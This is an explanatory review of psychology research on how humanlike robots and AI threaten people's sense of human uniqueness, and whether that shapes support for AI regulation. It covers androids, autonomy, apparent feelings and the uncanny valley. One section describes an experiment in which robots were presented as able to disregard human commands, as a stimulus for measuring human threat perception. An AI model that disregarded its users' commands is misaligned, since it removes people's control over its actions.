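# Perceived threats to human uniqueness and public support for AI regulation

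## What human uniqueness means and why people defend it

Human uniqueness is the belief that humans have qualities nothing else has. Some machines now look or act like people, or seem to have feelings like theirs. For about a decade, psychologists have tested whether people see such machines as a threat to that belief, and whether people who see this threat want governments to limit AI. Many of the early experiments used pictures or videos of robots.

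*Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) describes an online study in which 182 adults each saw photographs of a robot. Some saw an android, which is built to pass for a person. Others saw a humanoid, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine, or a mechanical robot, such as the four-legged Toshiba explorer used at the Fukushima nuclear plant. People who saw an android rated it as more damaging to humans and their identity than people who saw a mechanical robot rated theirs. Ferrari and colleagues proposed that an android blurs the line between people and machines, and that people respond as members of a group whose boundary has become unclear. This explanation has little to do with what the robots can do. It draws on an idea that psychologists first developed to explain how human groups treat each other, so it is not obvious why it might apply to machines.

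### Why groups want to be different

The idea comes from social identity theory, an account of how belonging to groups shapes what people think of themselves and of outsiders. Jetten (2025), in *Social Identity*, traces the theory to experiments by the psychologist Henri Tajfel in the early 1970s. Tajfel divided English schoolboys into two groups by something trivial, such as which painting they preferred, and asked them to award points to members of both groups. The boys favoured their own group, although the groups had no history and nothing to compete for.

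In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) noted that participants in these experiments cared more about beating the other group than about how much their own group received. They would accept a smaller sum for their own group if it meant a wider margin over the other. They favoured their own group even when told that chance alone had decided which group they were in. Tajfel and Turner concluded that people want their groups to compare well with others and to be distinct from them, which psychologists call positive distinctiveness.

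Parts of the theory have not held up. Tajfel and Turner assumed that people seek self-esteem, but Jetten reports that researchers have largely abandoned the hypothesis that favourable comparisons raise it, for lack of evidence. Strong attachment to a group also does not lead directly to bias, since a competitive setting can bring bias out and a cooperative one can reduce it. The research on machines depends mostly on the theory's claims about comparison and distinctness, which are better supported.

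Tajfel and Turner argue that a group compares itself only with relevant rivals. Similarity helps make a rival relevant, so the pressure to be different should grow as another group becomes more similar. Tajfel and Turner cite an experiment in which 144 male arts and science students worked in groups of three and then rated their own group's work against another's. On some measures, the students were more biased against a similar group than against a dissimilar one. But this depended on what the experimenters had told them about who was better at the task. When the experimenters left open whether arts or science students were better, the students were no more biased against a similar group, and sometimes less.

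Reactive distinctiveness is the prediction that a group will try to restore a difference it feels it is losing. A rival prediction, reflective distinctiveness, is that people treat two groups differently because the groups are already clearly different. *Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (2004), a meta-analysis of 60 tests on human groups, found an overall effect indistinguishable from zero, because the two tendencies appeared under different conditions. Similarity between groups led people to favour their own group in their behaviour, but their judgments of the groups followed the reflective pattern. People who identified strongly with their group showed the reactive pattern, and weak identifiers showed the reflective one.

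This is a weaker foundation than many papers on robots suggest. Experiments on machines mostly collect questionnaire ratings, which resemble the judgments in that meta-analysis more than the behaviour. If the findings carry over, we could reasonably expect a defensive reaction mainly from people for whom being human is an important part of who they are.

People can restore a difference without hostility. Tajfel and Turner describe responses they call social creativity, in which a group changes the terms of the comparison. In one study they cite, children given poor materials for building a hut turned their attention to what they could make around it instead. A group can also decide that a trait it once saw as a weakness is a strength, or stop comparing itself with the rival. Tajfel and Turner expected high-status groups to look for new distinctions too, once their superiority came into question.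 Humans have long held higher status than machines, and someone who learns that computers now win at chess can decide that chess was never central to being human. In 2025, Xu, Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to robots in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*. Their three experiments tested whether people who see robots as able to plan and act come to regard those abilities as less central to humanity.

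### Whether "human" is a group at all

Tajfel and Turner's definition of intergroup behaviour may apply to how people treat machines, even though machines are not a group in the ordinary sense. It requires only that the person acting sorts themselves and the other party into different social categories. Their definition of a group is stricter: people who see themselves as members of the same category and have some feeling about belonging to it. Nobody has suggested that the robots in these experiments meet it. People also seldom think about being human, because nearly everyone they deal with is human, and it is unclear whether a machine counts as a *social* category. However, Ferrari and colleagues point to research in which people spontaneously compare humans with machines when they try to say what is essentially human.

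Some direct evidence also suggests that machines can make people think of humans as one group. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, reasoned that the differences between a Christian and a Muslim look small next to a robot. Their six studies had 3,312 participants. In one, 323 people read either an article about robots taking over more human jobs or one dismissing automation as a fad. Those who read about robots taking jobs named fewer human groups that they would not want as neighbours. In the last two studies, a stronger sense of common humanity statistically accounted for the fall in prejudice.

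The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the newspaper study. That study also had no neutral article for comparison, so either article could have shifted readers' views. Jackson and colleagues designed a subtler follow-up for that reason. Their results also depend on robots being unlike people. They make it plausible that people can see humans as a group when a machine is around, as the theory requires, but it is harder to say what happens when machines become more like people.

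### The qualities that separate humans from machines

People seem to hold at least two ideas about what makes them human. In a 2006 model of dehumanization, the denial of humanness to other people, Haslam separated uniquely human traits from human nature traits. Uniquely human traits are those people think animals lack, such as refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher reasoning. Human nature traits are those people consider central to being human, whether or not animals share them, such as emotion, warmth and curiosity. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives everyday examples: politeness is uniquely human but not part of human nature, curiosity is part of human nature but not uniquely human, imagination is both, and timidity is neither.

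In three studies that Haslam describes, participants rated personality traits on how uniquely human they were and how much they belonged to human nature, and the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or ran in opposite directions. People saw human nature traits as deep-seated, universal and present early in life, and uniquely human traits as acquired later and varying between people and cultures. People liken someone who seems to lack uniquely human traits to an animal, and someone who seems to lack human nature to a machine. In a test of automatic associations, participants linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata.

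If this is right, people distinguish themselves from machines mostly by feeling and only partly by intelligence. A program that reasons well has a trait that separates humans from animals. That may be unsettling, but it doesn't necessarily challenge what people think separates them from machines. A program that seems warm or curious comes closer to doing so.

A second framework concerns minds in general. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters two at a time, and collected 2,399 completed surveys. The characters included a baby, an adult man, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about a single mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or about a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. When the researchers looked at which capacities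 went together, they found two dimensions:

- Experience is the capacity to feel, and covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy, among others.
- Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and covered self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought, among others.

Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. According to the summary of the findings by Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024) in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, they placed robots in the middle on agency and very low on experience.

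Agency and experience correlate with different moral judgments. The more agency a character had, the more respondents thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82). The more experience it had, the more painful they thought it would be to harm it (0.85). Gray and colleagues connect agency with responsibility, and experience with rights. So a machine that appears to feel resembles a person and also starts to look like something that others could wrong.

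These correlations come from only 13 characters, one of them a robot, and from volunteers who answered well before chatbots could hold a conversation. The number of dimensions is also unsettled, as Giger and colleagues describe later work that found three: bodily sensations, emotions and morality, and perception and thought. The two frameworks only partly overlap. Hunger, for example, counts as experience but does not separate humans from animals. In both, though, feeling separates humans from machines more sharply than thinking does.

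### Two kinds of threat

To explain how a blurred line between humans and machines could come to feel dangerous, researchers borrow from integrated threat theory, which classifies the ways people can feel that an outside group endangers their own. Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, define realistic threat as the prospect of tangible harm, such as injury or economic loss. Symbolic threat concerns a group's values and identity. *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (2006), a review of the field, lists distinctiveness threat as a further type. In studies of machines, this is the sense that the line between humans and machines is blurring. It differs from identity threat, the perceived danger to what it means to be human, because a person could notice the blurring without minding it.

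Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, adapted survey questions about ethnic and national groups and put them to 311 American adults who had watched a video about robots. Participants rated their agreement with each item on a seven-point scale. One item for realistic threat was "In the long run, robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing," and one for identity threat was "Technological advancements in the area of robotics are threatening to human uniqueness."

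People who agreed with one set of items tended to agree with the other. The correlation was 0.65, so the two scores shared a little over 40% of their variation. This makes it hard to tell whether someone who wants robots restricted is worried about humanity's special place, about jobs and safety, or about machines in general. Gabbiadini (2026) has since applied the same two concepts beyond robots, measuring both in 138 people who watched a short video that came from either an AI system or a human.

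Stephan and Stephan argue that a sense of threat produces fear and anger, makes people worse at processing information, and leads to hostile intentions. They acknowledge that they are speculating in places, and nearly all the research they draw on comes from Western countries.

### From a machine to a political decision

Put together, these ideas suggest a path from a humanlike machine to a law:

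1. A machine shows a humanlike cue, such as a face, a skill or an apparent feeling.
2. People find it harder to say what separates humans from machines.
3. They take this as a threat to what it means to be human, perhaps alongside a threat to jobs or safety.
4. They become afraid of the machine, or they dismiss it, by denying that it has the quality in question or by deciding that the quality never mattered much.
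5. Their views on what governments should do about AI change.
6. Those views affect votes, consultations or legislation.

Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold. A person might feel threatened and simply avoid the product. The fourth step matters most for politics because its two branches could lead in opposite directions. Fear seems likely to raise support for limits on AI, whereas someone who dismisses AI as a clever trick may see little to regulate. In *Defending Human Identity*, a conference abstract covering ten studies, Wang (2026) reports that people who think AI can gain only at humans' expense perceive a greater threat to human identity and respond partly by denying that AI is competent.

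AI regulation here means any government rule about how organisations develop, sell or use AI. Examples include requirements to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, licences, safety tests, and bans on developing certain systems. The definition excludes public funding for research, which Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked about, because a taxpayer can object to paying for robots without wanting any rule about them.

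## How a humanlike appearance makes robots seem threatening

The simplest humanlike cue is a machine's appearance. Ferrari and colleagues isolated it fairly well by using photographs, which show almost nothing of what a robot can do. The participants in the first of their two studies were Italians with an average age of 28. The photographs showed three mechanical robots, three humanoids and three androids, including Geminoid DK, a robotic double of a real man.

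After seeing one robot, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the robot lessens the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that it "could easily be used for evil", and that it "will soon control humans". The four ratings averaged 3.23 for androids, 2.62 for humanoids and 2.19 for mechanical robots. Androids clearly scored higher than the other two types, but the difference between humanoids and mechanical robots was not quite statistically significant.

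All three averages are below 4, the point at which people neither agree nor disagree. On average, people who saw an android mildly disagreed that it was damaging, and people who saw the other robots disagreed more strongly. People were less reassured about the android, but calling this fear would be an exaggeration.

The four statements also measure different things, and only the first is plainly about human identity. A participant might agree with the statement about evil for practical reasons, since a robot that can pass for a person could help someone commit fraud. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledged this mixture and reported that answers to the four statements were highly correlated and that each showed a similar pattern. These findings rule out one odd item producing the result, but they don't establish which concern came first.

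### Tracing the effect to appearance

Androids differ from other robots in several ways, and people may also imagine that an android has more of a mind. To find out which difference mattered, Ferrari and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect appears to run through a third variable. Participants had rated how human their robot looked, with averages of 4.91 for androids, 2.15 for humanoids and 1.22 for mechanical robots. The analysis went as follows:

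1. The researchers coded mechanical robots as 0, humanoids as 1 and androids as 2. Each step up this scale raised perceived damage by 0.51 points.
2. Each step also raised the rating of human appearance by 1.84 points.
3. With the type of robot held constant, each extra point of human appearance went with 0.39 more points of damage.
4. Multiplying 1.84 by 0.39 gives the part of the effect that runs through appearance, which they reported as 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.2.
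5. Subtracting 0.71 from the total of 0.51 leaves −0.20, which was not distinguishable from zero. (The paper prints this figure without the minus sign, but the sum only works with it.)

So once the researchers accounted for how human a robot looked, its type made no detectable difference to the damage score.

The researchers then tested whether attributed mind explained the damage scores. Participants had rated whether the robot seemed able to feel fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and androids scored highest, at 2.39, compared with 1.80 for humanoids and 1.35 for mechanical robots. But people who saw more feeling in the same type of robot did not reliably see more damage, as they would have if attributed mind explained the scores. The same was true of traits that people associate with human nature, such as being friendly or impulsive.

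This evidence against a role for perceived mind is weaker than it looks. Ferrari and colleagues reported no such test for agency, although androids scored higher than mechanical robots on agency too. Scores for feeling were also close to the bottom of the scale, as one would expect from photographs, which left little variation that could explain perceived threat. The results suggest that an android can seem threatening even when people don't think it feels, but they provide little evidence about machines that talk about their feelings.

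This kind of mediation analysis also does not prove causation. The researchers controlled which robot each person saw, but not how human that person judged it to be. Someone may agree that an android "looks too much like a human", one of the three statements about appearance, because they already find it sinister. The words "too much" imply disapproval, so some of the statement's correlation with perceived damage could come from its wording.

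### Measuring the blurred line

Unlike the first study, the second measured whether people thought the robots blurred the line between humans and machines. Its participants were 51 psychology students at the University of Trento, 49 of them women, and each rated all three types of robot. One of the new statements was "This type of robot blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines."

Ferrari and colleagues adapted these statements from research on impostors, people who falsely claim to belong to a group. In that research, gay participants judged that a straight person claiming to be gay blurred the boundary between gay and straight people. An android does not choose to deceive anyone, but Ferrari and colleagues argue that it can dilute a group's identity in much the same way, by increasing the number of things that look like members.

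Androids scored 4.47 for blurring the line between humans and machines, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. Perceived damage followed the same order, and this time the android average was just above the scale's midpoint, at 4.16. Ferrari and colleagues note that seeing every type of robot encourages people to compare them. It may also have made the purpose of the study easy to guess.

In the mediation analysis, human appearance accounted for most of the difference between types of robot in ratings of blurring. Once appearance was in the model, the F statistic for type of robot, a measure of how strongly it predicted the ratings, fell from 79 to under 5. Blurring accounted for less of the difference in ratings of damage, where the F statistic fell from 55 to 15 once blurring was in the model. Either something else about androids also bothered people, or the three questions about blurring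 did not fully capture it.

Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, repeated the design three times with students recruited through a Dutch university, most of them women. The first two studies used the earlier stimuli and the third used new pictures. Average perceived damage was similar each time:

| Study | Participants | Android | Humanoid | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues, first study | 182 | 3.23 | 2.62 | 2.19 |
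| Ferrari and colleagues, second study | 51 | 4.16 | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Müller and colleagues, first study | 55 | 4.12 | 2.56 | 2.02 |
| Müller and colleagues, second study | 60 | 4.03 | 2.60 | 1.97 |
| Müller and colleagues, third study | 67 | 4.57 | 2.60 | 2.11 |

In all three Dutch studies, blurring statistically accounted for the gap between androids and the other robots, so the pattern is reproducible, at least among young European students looking at pictures. But the android score was lowest, and the gap smallest, in the only study where each person saw just one type of robot and so had nothing to compare it with.

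### Other explanations for the unease

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. Affinity then drops sharply and recovers only when the robot is indistinguishable from a healthy person. This dip is the uncanny valley. Mori ran no studies to support the idea, as Ratajczyk points out in *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (2025). But more than two-thirds of later studies have found the effect, according to Diel and MacDorman's *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (2021).

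The photographs of robots cannot show whether perceived damage follows Mori's curve. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, states that a proper test needs at least five levels of humanlikeness, from artificial to fully human, and a direct measure of eeriness. Ferrari and colleagues used three levels, none of them a real person, and reported no ratings of eeriness. Perceived damage rose across those three levels, but it could either fall or keep rising as appearance becomes fully human.

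Mori's curve implies that unease disappears once a robot looks exactly like a person. But if people are defending a boundary between humans and machines, such a robot should cause the most unease, because no visible difference remains. This would be hard to test, since participants would have to know that the robot was a machine.

Mori described a curve and left its cause open. Three explanations compete with the idea of a threatened boundary:

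- **Category ambiguity:** people are uneasy because they cannot tell whether they are looking at a person or a machine.
- **Atypical features:** people are uneasy because the parts don't belong together, as with a lifelike head on a mechanical body or a human voice coming from a robot's head.
- **Perceived mind:** people are uneasy because the machine seems able to feel, which they don't expect of machines. Gray and Wegner proposed this in *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012).

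All of these explanations can explain why people react worse to androids than to mechanical robots, so that finding doesn't favor one over another. A statistical link between humanlike appearance and perceived damage doesn't either, because a very humanlike robot is also harder to classify, more likely to look slightly wrong and more likely to seem to have a mind.

One detail of the second Italian study counts against category ambiguity. The researchers told participants that every photograph showed a real robot, so although the students may have been briefly confused, they were not in lasting doubt about whether the androids were people. They still agreed that androids blurred the line between humans and machines.

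Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, directly compared ambiguity with atypical features. They showed 60 photographs to 72 people, mostly students in the Boston area, who could press a key to make a picture disappear. Ten photographs showed plainly mechanical humanoids, ten showed androids that were hard to classify (such as Geminoid DK, which had also appeared in the Italian studies), ten showed robots with mismatched parts, and the rest showed people.

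Participants rated the mismatched robots the eeriest, at 6.09 on average, compared with 3.57 for androids, 2.50 for mechanical humanoids and 1.26 for ordinary people. They also removed 46% of the mismatched robots from the screen, against 32% of the androids and 30% of the mechanical humanoids. Yet they misclassified the mismatched robots only 3% of the time, compared with 26% for androids. Difficulty of classification therefore does not explain why the mismatched robots were the most disturbing.

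The result was reversed for photographs of people. Participants rated people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole eye as eerier (6.05) than people with bionic limbs (4.50). But they also rated the black-eyed people as highly atypical, so this comparison does not separate the two explanations well.

Some researchers still defend the category ambiguity explanation. An experiment by MacDorman and Chattopadhyay seemed to favour inconsistent realism, but Kawabe, Sasaki and colleagues (2016) replied in *When categorization-based stranger avoidance explains the uncanny valley* that the same data were consistent with people avoiding strangers they find difficult to categorise.

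There is some reason to think that eeriness and threat are different. If they were the same, the results of Strait and colleagues would also be a problem for Ferrari and colleagues, because androids should then have come out worst. Strait and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots, which includes a statement that robots will dominate society. None of the 48 correlations between these attitudes and aversion to the pictures was significant, although a sample of 72 could easily miss a weak link. Still, it seems that someone can find a robot creepy without thinking that robots are bad for society. Ferrari and colleagues measured the second judgment, which is closer to a view about regulation.

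Diel and MacDorman provide another reason to distinguish eeriness from a perceived threat to human uniqueness. They asked 136 people to rate 50 images, including faces with the eyes and mouth turned upside down and houses with inverted doors and windows. On a 100-point scale, the inversion raised eeriness by 49 points for human faces, 31 for cats and 13 for houses. A picture of a house doesn't threaten anyone's sense of being human, so at least some eeriness has a different source.

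In Diel and MacDorman's comparison, two theories each predicted eight of nine effects. One is based on configural processing, the way people perceive a face as a whole from the arrangement of its parts. The other is based on atypical features, whose effect grows as the image becomes more humanlike. Category uncertainty predicted only three. The comparison did not include threat to human identity, however, and none of the images showed a robot.

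The evidence on perceived mind is less consistent. In their second and third studies, Müller and colleagues tested whether the agency or experience people attributed to robots explained why some robots blurred the line between humans and machines more than others. It did in four of twelve comparisons, while appearance explained the difference in five of six. Appearance also explained more of the difference. Between mechanical robots and androids in the third study, it accounted for 3.72 points of the difference in blurring when tested alone, compared with 0.89 for experience and 0.54 for agency.

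Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have believed that the robots in the pictures had minds, or that their samples were too small to detect a weaker effect. In both studies, people who attributed more feeling to mechanical robots also rated them as more damaging, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.25. Seeing a mind in a robot may therefore make it more threatening without blurring the distinction between humans and machines. Machines that behave as if they feel are a better test of this than photographs.

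The boundary account is strongest at explaining why people think androids would harm humans as a group, which is what it was designed to explain. It explains eeriness less well, and there is better evidence that eeriness comes from mismatched or distorted features.

### Videos, avatars and robots in the room

Ferrari and colleagues downloaded most of their photographs in 2013, and people now meet humanlike machines in other forms. Ratajczyk analysed 224,544 YouTube comments on videos of 33 real robots. Commenters used words such as "scary" and "creepy" more often about very humanlike robots. An uncanny valley appeared only when he ranked the robots by their facial features. The comments were spontaneous, an advantage over questionnaires, but the videos differed in much more than the robots' appearance.

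The pattern is different for avatars. Ratajczyk had 94 people meet four characters in a virtual café, and the robotic characters were generally eerier than the humanlike ones, although the eeriest of the four was moderately humanlike. In another experiment, with 116 people in virtual reality, a robot-looking character was again eerier than a humanlike one, and whether participants believed that an AI or a person was behind it made no reliable difference on its own. *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) summarises an earlier experiment with computer-generated faces, in which affinity levelled off as the faces became more realistic, with no real uncanny valley.

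It is unclear why humanlike avatars are less disturbing than androids, though people may simply be used to human figures in games and films. But the café experiment did find one link to human uniqueness, in that people who believed in it more strongly rated the most uncanny character as eerier. Ferrari and colleagues cite a similar American result, in which people who saw robots and humans as mutually exclusive categories found androids eerier. Explanations based only on mismatched features would not predict these results.

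Some experiments have failed to find that humanlike machines are more threatening. In *I Can See It in Your Eyes* (2021), a study of repeated interactions with robots, participants noticed that one robot was more humanlike than another, but their ratings of threat and discomfort did not change as the researchers had expected. *Does the Goal Matter?* (2021) found no overall effect of humanlikeness on threat. Perceived threat did depend on whether people saw a virtual agent, a filmed robot or a physical one, and the virtual agent seemed more threatening than the filmed robot. Participants in both studies rated threat alongside qualities such as likability, so they may have been judging the machine in front of them more than its effect on humanity. But a more humanlike appearance may not be enough to increase threat even when the questions are about humanity. Yogeeswaran and colleagues found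 no significant difference in threat between an android and a humanoid when participants knew nothing about how the robots' abilities compared with people's.

Familiarity may also weaken the reaction. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites evidence that repeated exposure makes robots less eerie. Ferrari and colleagues mention a study in which 24 people interacted with an android, and 45 of their 70 comments included some positive feeling. Strait and colleagues doubted that familiarity has this effect, because aversion in their study was unrelated to existing attitudes, but they did not test the effect of exposure.

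*Public acceptance of cybernetic avatars in the service sector* (2026) reports a survey in Dubai in which people explained their views on ultra-realistic androids in customer service. The researchers analysed answers from 505 people who favoured the idea and 158 who opposed it, leaving out those who were neutral. Some supporters said a humanlike robot would be more comfortable to talk to. Others liked that the androids fit Dubai's image as a city of the future, which suggests that local attitudes to technology can matter as much as the robot's appearance.

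## Ability, autonomy and apparent feelings as sources of threat

Most AI systems have no face or body, so any threat they pose to people's belief in human uniqueness must come from something other than their appearance, such as what they can do, how freely they act or whether they seem to have feelings.

### Autonomy

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) tested whether a robot's apparent autonomy makes people feel threatened. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some people as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and also to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and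 were more opposed to robotics research.

These ratings were about robots in general, so people judged a whole category of machine from a few examples. This matters for politics because laws usually apply to categories.

A robot that can disobey raises obvious fears about safety. The threat to human identity is less obvious, but it may arise because refusing an order suggests a will, which people may think of as human. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* points out that researchers use the word "autonomy" inconsistently. Some apply it to any machine of a general type, as in "autonomous vehicle", while others connect it with mind, agency or free will. People who hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot may dislike having less control over it or feel threatened by its intelligence.

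Złotowski and colleagues compared robots that could disregard commands with robots that could only follow them, which leaves both explanations open. The experiment didn't include a machine that acts alone and always obeys, so it doesn't show how people would react to one. Such machines are common. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, works without supervision, but nobody expects it to refuse to stop.

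Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for part of the rise in negative attitudes and in opposition to research, and realistic threat was often the stronger. This suggests that worries about jobs and safety did more than worries about human identity to turn people against robotics research. But this mediation analysis has the same weakness as those in the studies that used photographs of androids. If the two threat scores also overlapped as heavily as they did for Yogeeswaran and colleagues, the analysis could not separate their effects very precisely.

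### Loss of control

*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) proposes a Model of Autonomous Technology Threat, in which threat has two causes. The immediate cause is concern about one's physical safety, which the paper connects with how much control a person has over the situation. The distant cause is a more abstract concern about human uniqueness. Both add to a general feeling of threat, which makes people less willing to accept the technology.

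To test the model, the researchers invited 125 people to a laboratory to interact with a character in virtual reality. Participants believed that the character represented a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The researchers used path analysis, which estimates how strongly each variable in a proposed chain of causes and effects predicts the next. A person's sense of control and their attitudes about human uniqueness each predicted how threatened they felt. People who felt more threatened were also more averse to the system.

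The results fit the model, but they are correlations, and other models could fit them too. Someone who already dislikes AI might report less control, more threat and more aversion for that reason alone. The task may also have contributed to these reactions, since many people would feel uncomfortable having any stranger assess their personality. Still, a virtual character cannot physically hurt anyone, so the link between control and threat suggests that losing control can be unpleasant even without physical danger.

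Liebold and colleagues modeled concern about human uniqueness as one of the causes of threat, whereas in the experiment on disobedient robots, threat to identity was a response to a machine. The two accounts are compatible, because people who care about human uniqueness may be the ones who react most strongly when a machine seems to challenge it. But the path analysis can't show that an autonomous machine made anyone more concerned about uniqueness.

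People do not always want more control. *How does peoples' perception of control depend on the criticality of a task performed by a robot* (2019) describes a study in which 50 people each had a robot perform several tasks. They felt more in control when the robot was semi-autonomous, but they preferred it to work automatically when it carried biscuits. They considered booking a doctor's appointment the most critical of the four tasks, and they did not want the robot to choose the date because that made them feel infantilised.

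This suggests that autonomy bothers people more when a machine makes decisions for them than when it saves them effort. The objection to the appointment seems to be about dignity. This is closer to identity threat than to fear of injury, though it concerns the person's own standing rather than humanity's.

### Machines that seem to feel

The clearest experiment on feeling used a machine with no humanlike appearance at all. For *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner gave 45 people, with an average age of 19, a questionnaire describing a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. There were three versions of the description:

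- In the control version, the Delta-Cray was like a normal computer but much more powerful.
- In the agency version, it could carry out actions independently, with self-control and the ability to plan ahead.
- In the experience version, it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions.

Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The computer described as able to feel scored 3.27, compared with 1.36 for the one described as able to plan and 1.22 for the control, and the last two scores did not differ significantly. Participants had accepted that the planning computer could plan, so their low unease was not due to ignoring the description.

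An earlier experiment in the same paper found a weaker version of this effect with a robot. Participants watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a childlike face. Some saw its face, and others saw it only from behind, where its wiring was visible. Unease averaged 1.77 among those who saw the face and 1.32 among those who saw the wiring, and people who thought Kaspar could feel were more uneasy. How much agency participants attributed to it made no detectable difference. The Delta-Cray result is stronger evidence because the gap was much larger and because Gray and Wegner directly varied whether the machine could feel.

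If the unease comes from a violated expectation, as they proposed, a person who cannot feel should also be unsettling. In a third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man with a description of his mental abilities. He made people more uneasy when he was described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than when he was described as unable to plan or make goals (1.98) or as normal (1.88).

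This result makes the role of human uniqueness harder to judge. A man who can't feel doesn't undermine humanity's special place the way a feeling computer might. But he does blur the line between people and machines, so a perceived threat to that boundary could also explain why he is unsettling. Participants in these experiments didn't rate whether the computer or the man threatened human identity.

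A side study also complicates the idea that people see feeling as more distinctively human than thinking. Gray and Wegner asked 28 other people how well words for agency and experience described typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher than computers on both, by about the same amount. Gray and Wegner suggested that people's stated views about the human mind centre on agency, while their emotional expectations centre on feeling. A sample this small could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result is a reason to be careful about questionnaires that ask directly what makes humans unique.

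Other researchers have found that agency can be unsettling too. *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, reported four online experiments in which people read short descriptions of a new generation of robots. In the first, people found robots that could feel the eeriest, but they also found robots that could plan and control themselves eerier than robots without a mind. Müller and colleagues found that people who attributed more agency to a robot sometimes rated it as more damaging to humans. The six correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and four were statistically significant. So reactions to the planning Delta-Cray probably understate how people react to agency, perhaps because planning is less surprising in a computer than in a robot.

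*Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017) tested apparent feeling together with autonomy. According to Digital Trends, 92 people put on virtual reality headsets and watched the same scene of two characters making small talk and responding emotionally to each other. The researchers varied whether participants believed that people or computers controlled the characters, and whether they believed the characters' responses were scripted or autonomous. The characters seemed eeriest to participants who thought they were autonomous AI.

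All participants saw the same characters, so appearance cannot explain the difference. Stein and Ohler linked the effect to a threat to human distinctiveness, and proposed that people see empathy and social understanding as particularly human. The results fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with the characters having violated participants' expectations. The experiment also can't separate the effect of apparent feelings from that of apparent autonomy, because the eeriest characters seemed to have both.

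Later evidence is mixed. In Ratajczyk's virtual reality experiment, which varied beliefs about who was behind a character, appearance was the main influence on eeriness. But whether the character's supposed mind matched its appearance affected how realistic its behaviour seemed and how much participants liked it. Belief about a machine's mind can therefore produce unease when its appearance is held constant, but a strange appearance may mask the effect. Software without a body has much less of an appearance to mask it.

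### Being replaced in emotional work

Losing work to a machine is a more practical problem than finding one eerie, but it may also involve human uniqueness. In *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, Waytz and Norton (2014) asked whether people mind more when machines take over work that involves feeling than work that involves thinking.

Their first two experiments used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small online tasks for money. The workers considered being replaced by robotic computer programs, so these results apply more closely to today's AI than most research on robots does. They were uncomfortable with outsourcing both thinking and feeling tasks, but more so with feeling tasks. In the first experiment, 103 Americans rated both types, and comfort averaged 3.17 out of 7 for thinking tasks and 2.57 for feeling tasks. In the second, 266 workers each considered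 only one type, and the averages were 2.39 for thinking tasks and 1.75 for feeling tasks.

In a third experiment, 54 people read about six jobs, including heart surgeon, accountant and translator. Some participants read that a job needed emotion, and others read that the same job needed thought. Participants were more comfortable with robots taking a job when its description emphasised thought (4.01) than when it emphasised emotion (3.34). Their beliefs about how much feeling the job required statistically accounted for the difference.

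We would expect this if people were protecting feeling as a human quality, but they may also doubt that a robot can do emotional work. In the second experiment, the three statements were that outsourcing the tasks to robots "will be effective", "is a great idea" and "is unwise". Someone who expects the robot to do the job badly could judge outsourcing unfavourably on all three. The first experiment is better because participants rated whether outsourcing disturbed or threatened them, although those statements were still about the worker and not about humanity.

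Waytz and Norton found some support for the practical explanation when they showed 167 people two images of robots from the research on Kaspar and asked them to choose between the robots. For emotional jobs such as social work, 86% preferred the robot that seemed more capable of feeling, and for jobs such as data analysis, 71% preferred the other one. Yet 57% said the robot that seemed more capable of feeling made them more uneasy, a majority that was not quite statistically significant.

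The experiment shows that people can find a robot unsettling and still think it is the better choice of the two. Participants could not reject both robots, so the result does not show that they wanted a robot social worker. Unease may not lead to support for regulation, because someone who finds an emotional chatbot creepy may still want it to be available.

### From robots to chatbots

All of these experiments came before capable chatbots. The 2026 studies by Wang and Gabbiadini concern AI more broadly, but neither isolates autonomy or apparent feeling, so it is uncertain how far the findings on these cues apply to the systems people use today.

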